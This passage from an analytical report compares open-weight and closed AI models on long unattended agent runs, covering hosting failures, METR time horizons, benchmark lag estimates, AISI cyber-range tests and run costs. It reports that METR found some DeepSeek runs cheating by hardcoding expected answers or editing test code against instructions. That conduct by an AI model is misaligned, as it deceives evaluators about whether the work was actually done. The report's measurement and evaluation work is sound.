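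Splitting is worthwhile because each part can be checked and repeated. If the harness can recognise a failed part and retry it once, and the second try is independent of the first, success rises to 99.5% on each part and 98% on all four. The study did not test this.

### Where the model runs

A run can also end because the agent can no longer reach its model. *Beyond pass@1* reports this problem in a preliminary trial of 19 tasks, which used open models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosting companies. Three models on free plans reached their daily quotas partway through. They had finished only the short tasks, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%.

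Two more models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, relied on a single hosting company, which at some point had no capacity and returned "not found" errors. For the full study, the researchers replaced all five models with paid or more widely hosted versions and alternatives. MiniMax M2.5 had 16 possible hosts and Kimi K2.5 had 14. The researchers report that hosting problems stopped after these changes.

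Even rare service failures add up over a long run if the harness never retries. Retrying a model call is usually safe because nothing external has changed yet, but a quick retry doesn't help if the quota is exhausted.

Model providers can also block particular requests. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, the provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent, and the agent crashed. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, which would have looked like a normal result to an operator who wasn't watching the run.

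An operator who runs the weights on their own machine avoids quotas, unavailable hosts and the provider's filter, and knows exactly which version of the model they have. The same open model can behave differently from host to host, because hosts may compress its weights, limit its context or handle its tool calls differently. A service that switches between hosts keeps a run going but can change these conditions mid-run. Mittal had to drop three small models because their hosted versions didn't follow the required reply format.

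Hardware limits which models can be self-hosted. Li and Hai ran their 20 open models on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, using weights compressed to between four and five bits each. The largest models do not fit on such a machine. The smallest version of Ergo would need eight of these processors just to hold its weights. A model compressed to fit may also have a different error rate from the version a benchmark tested.

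The operator also has to handle power cuts, full disks and faulty memory. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rubey and colleagues introduced small random errors into a model's weights during 4,300 agent runs. The agents often recovered and completed the task, though they used more resources. In a few runs, the errors led to wrong results while the agent otherwise behaved normally.

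## How far open models trail closed ones in long runs

If a job is too hard for today's open models, the wait for one that can do it depends on how far open models trail closed ones in long runs. That gap may differ from the gap on short tests. If a closed model can already do the job unattended and open models are a few months behind, the limit is temporary. If closed models fail at the job too, an open model that caught up with them would still fail.

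### METR's measurements of open models

In June 2025, METR published time horizons for four models from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. Each model attempted each of 131 tasks eight times. The last two columns of the table, calculated from METR's figures, show how long before each open model's release a closed model first did at least as well.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Lag at 50% | Lag at 80% |
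|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2.2 min | 0.4 min | 15 months | 15 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5.2 min | 0.9 min | 18 months | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | 3.9 min | 3 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 min | 4.3 min | 3 months | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 min | 5.3 min | 5 months | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 min | 3.8 min | 6 months | 8 months |

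METR concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024. Its scores for the open models may be slightly low because it spent only about one working day adapting its harness to each, less than it spent on some earlier models.

R1-0528 has a longer 50% horizon than the original R1 but a shorter 80% horizon, so its reliability may have lagged behind its peak ability. The evidence is weak, though, because METR's confidence range for the 3.8-minute estimate runs from 1.1 to 11.5 minutes, and the drop could also be a side effect of its curve-fitting.

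METR also looked for cheating and confirmed 15 attempts by R1-0528 and 10 by DeepSeek-V3. Most often, the agent wrote the expected answers into its program or changed the test code despite being told not to. None of these attempts earned full marks, and METR scored them as zero.

According to its update log, METR added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, but the log doesn't list their time horizons. The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking, 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, are provisional because they were reported second-hand.

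Kimi K2 Thinking's reported 80% horizon of 15 minutes is somewhat lower than the roughly 19 minutes that a constant hazard rate would imply from its 50% horizon of 58 minutes. The shortfall is much larger for R1-0528, which has an 80% horizon of 3.8 minutes when a constant hazard rate would imply 10. In METR's 2025 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 54 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so Kimi K2 Thinking was about level with it at both success rates, a little more than eight months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. If the reported figures are right, Kimi K2 Thinking was no further behind in reliability than in peak ability.

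The best closed models had improved by then. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as Kimi K2 Thinking, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

METR's log lists no later open model up to its entry of 8 May 2026, although Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 all came out in that period. Their absence doesn't mean they did badly, since METR says it has limited capacity and prioritises evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. Open models also take extra work, because METR has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of its private tasks.

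Older horizons are hard to compare exactly with newer ones because METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it moved to its larger set of tasks, leaving out some that were far from the frontier. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction would change the estimated lag less than the horizons, since it would raise the horizons of both open and closed models.

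### The frontier in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results for the latest public models, including results on some more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that the best models can do has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

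The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One likely reason is that developers train the models with reinforcement learning, which works well in programming and mathematics because software can check an answer immediately. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

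This weakness limits how much open models can gain by catching up with closed ones. An open model that matched GPT-6 Astra would be much better at long programming projects, but it would probably still struggle to run a business whose results arrive slowly and have many possible causes. Sorting documents or repairing code that has good tests depends much less on this kind of judgement.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

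The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into an index, on which the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 4 months since January 2026. A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not freely available.

The second analysis divided each benchmark into score levels, usually five percentage points apart. For each level, it measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones 4.3 months later. The average includes only levels that an open model has eventually reached, so it leaves out anything that only closed models can do so far.

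The difference between public and private tests probably comes partly from training. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or fail to remove its questions from their training data. If developers of open models do this more, their models' scores on public tests will rise more than their performance on other work. An operator's own job is more like a private test, because no developer has trained a model on the operator's files.

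Private tests may exaggerate the gap for other reasons. Their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a fault in the hosting would lower the model's score. Closed developers have also had better access to some supposedly private material. OpenAI, for instance, had access to part of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test.

Scores on Epoch's index are uncertain. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, but its confidence range of 148 to 159 includes GPT-5.5's score of 158. The average gap of 8 points is also hard to convert precisely into months. It is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

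*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) provides a third estimate, based on four agent benchmarks combined, which cover programming, web research, customer service in banking and work in a terminal. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. In the previous generation of models, which introduced long reasoning before an answer, the equivalent wait was 8.5 months.

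When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, it had not necessarily reached the frontier, because Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This may help explain why Cloutier and colleagues find that open models are catching up faster, while the analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. The two studies also use different tests. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their combined measure.

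None of these estimates directly measures how long an agent can run unattended. Epoch's index measures general capability, and Cloutier and colleagues tested separate tasks, not runs lasting days. The private benchmarks include METR's time horizons, but most of the others test mathematics, reasoning or short programming tasks.

A model's lag can also depend heavily on the length of the task. Kimi K3 scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on short terminal tasks, but completed less than half as many of the three-hour ones. But it scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the marathon coding projects. An operator therefore can't assume that a model four months behind on a general index is also four months behind on a particular long job.

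### How far unattended runs got

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses simulated computer networks to test how well agents carry out long sequences of dependent steps. The tests measure offensive cybersecurity skills, but they also provide some of the best direct comparisons of open and closed models running unattended. One test, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, about ten times the average in the first version of the long terminal benchmark.

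In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed ones. On short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On a 32-step test, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading model at cybersecurity when it was released.

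This is consistent with open models lagging further behind on long runs. But AISI considers the comparison on long tests weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, where it stalled. AISI can't tell from these records whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Starting fresh runs at the point of the stall would help to separate the two. If the model then got past it easily, the earlier history was probably the problem, but if it stalled again, the step was probably too hard.

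A lag of several months can mean a large difference in how many runs succeed. In May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the entire 32-step test in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GLM-5.2, released the following month, still typically stalled after step 11.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3 the same summer (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American systems, despite strong scores on general benchmarks.

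By December, an open model had reached the level of a closed model from June. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well across three new simulated networks with stronger security. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four or five months. AISI says the gap has "broadly held" since July, and notes that Claude Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

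Kimi K3.1 Pro finished one of the new networks in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 finished it in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With so few attempts, Kimi's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so these results can't show which model is better. Neither model finished the hardest network.

An open model can now complete a long chain of dependent steps without help, but it did so in only three in ten runs. An operator who started a single run and left would usually have returned to find it unfinished.

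### Why reliability might lag more than peak ability

Direct evidence is mixed on whether open models lag further behind in reliability. The results for DeepSeek-R1-0528 fit that pattern, while those for DeepSeek-V3-0324 and the reported figures for Kimi K2 Thinking don't. Still, there are several reasons to expect a larger lag on long unattended jobs.

Small differences in per-step accuracy compound over long runs. If any error is fatal, a closed model that gets 98% of steps right would complete 52% of 32-step runs, and an open model that gets 96% right would complete 27%. If both models improve at the same pace, the open one may reach 98% only a few months later, but until then it will fail much more often.

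Developers also have more reason to work on what benchmarks measure. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can raise a model's score on a public test by training it in many environments that closely resemble the test. An average score falls only slightly if the model occasionally makes a disastrous mistake, even though one could end a week-long run. A company with many business customers can learn about these rare failures from their complaints, whereas the developer of a downloadable model may never hear about runs on private machines.

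Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, could have a similar effect. A model trained mainly on another model's best work gets many examples of tasks going well but fewer of how to recover from the mistakes it tends to make. According to The Decoder, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. Even if the accusation is true, nobody has shown that this made Kimi K3 less reliable over long runs, and its strong result on the marathon coding projects is evidence against it.

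The harness matters too. Anthropic develops Claude together with Claude Code, its own programming harness, and Cloutier and colleagues say this is partly why they prefer Fable in daily work. Someone who downloads an open model may have to adapt a general harness to it. A test that uses the same simple harness for every model won't measure the advantage of a harness well matched to its model.

To measure the lag in reliability, researchers would need to give open and closed models the same long jobs many times and compare how often each succeeds several times in a row. They would also need to record what happened in each failed run, because a run that stalled and a run that deleted the customer's files both score zero, although the deletion is much worse for an operator.

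### What a lag of months means for an operator

When the frontier is moving quickly, a short lag in time can mean a large difference in the length of task a model can do. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that is m months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(m/3.6)

The table applies this to a closed model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. It assumes that lags measured on other tests also apply to task length.

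| Lag | Basis for the lag | Difference in task length | Open model's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI's index | 2.2 times | 19 hours |
| 7 months | AISI's long tests | 3.8 times | 10 hours |
| 10 months | Upper estimate on private benchmarks | 6.9 times | 6 hours |

If the lag stays the same, the ratio between the open and closed horizons also stays the same, but the difference in hours keeps growing. Open models would always look limited beside the best closed ones, even as they became able to do much longer jobs. An operator with a six-hour task cares more about how long a job open models can do than about how far they trail closed ones.

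Open models will take longer to become dependable than the lag suggests, because METR's 80% horizons are typically a sixth to a quarter as long as its 50% horizons. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 50% to 80% success on tasks of the same length would take another seven to nine months. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, which METR has found to be roughly true so far.

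Open models' lower prices make up for some of the difference. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts would help on jobs DeepSeek can sometimes do, provided the operator can check the results. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, and other hosts may charge more or less.

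Future lags could also be longer. In July, AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since reached the level of the later Mythos 5 on the new networks, but that doesn't mean open models will match the next jump. If open developers have relied on distillation or on restricted American chips, as Kratsios alleges of Moonshot, tighter controls could slow them down.

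Even while open models trail closed ones, they have one advantage for unattended work, which is that the operator's copy doesn't change. An error rate measured on the operator's own documents therefore stays relevant as long as the documents, harness and hardware stay similar. A newer model may have a lower average error rate, but the operator has to repeat the tests because the new model may fail on documents the old one handled correctly.
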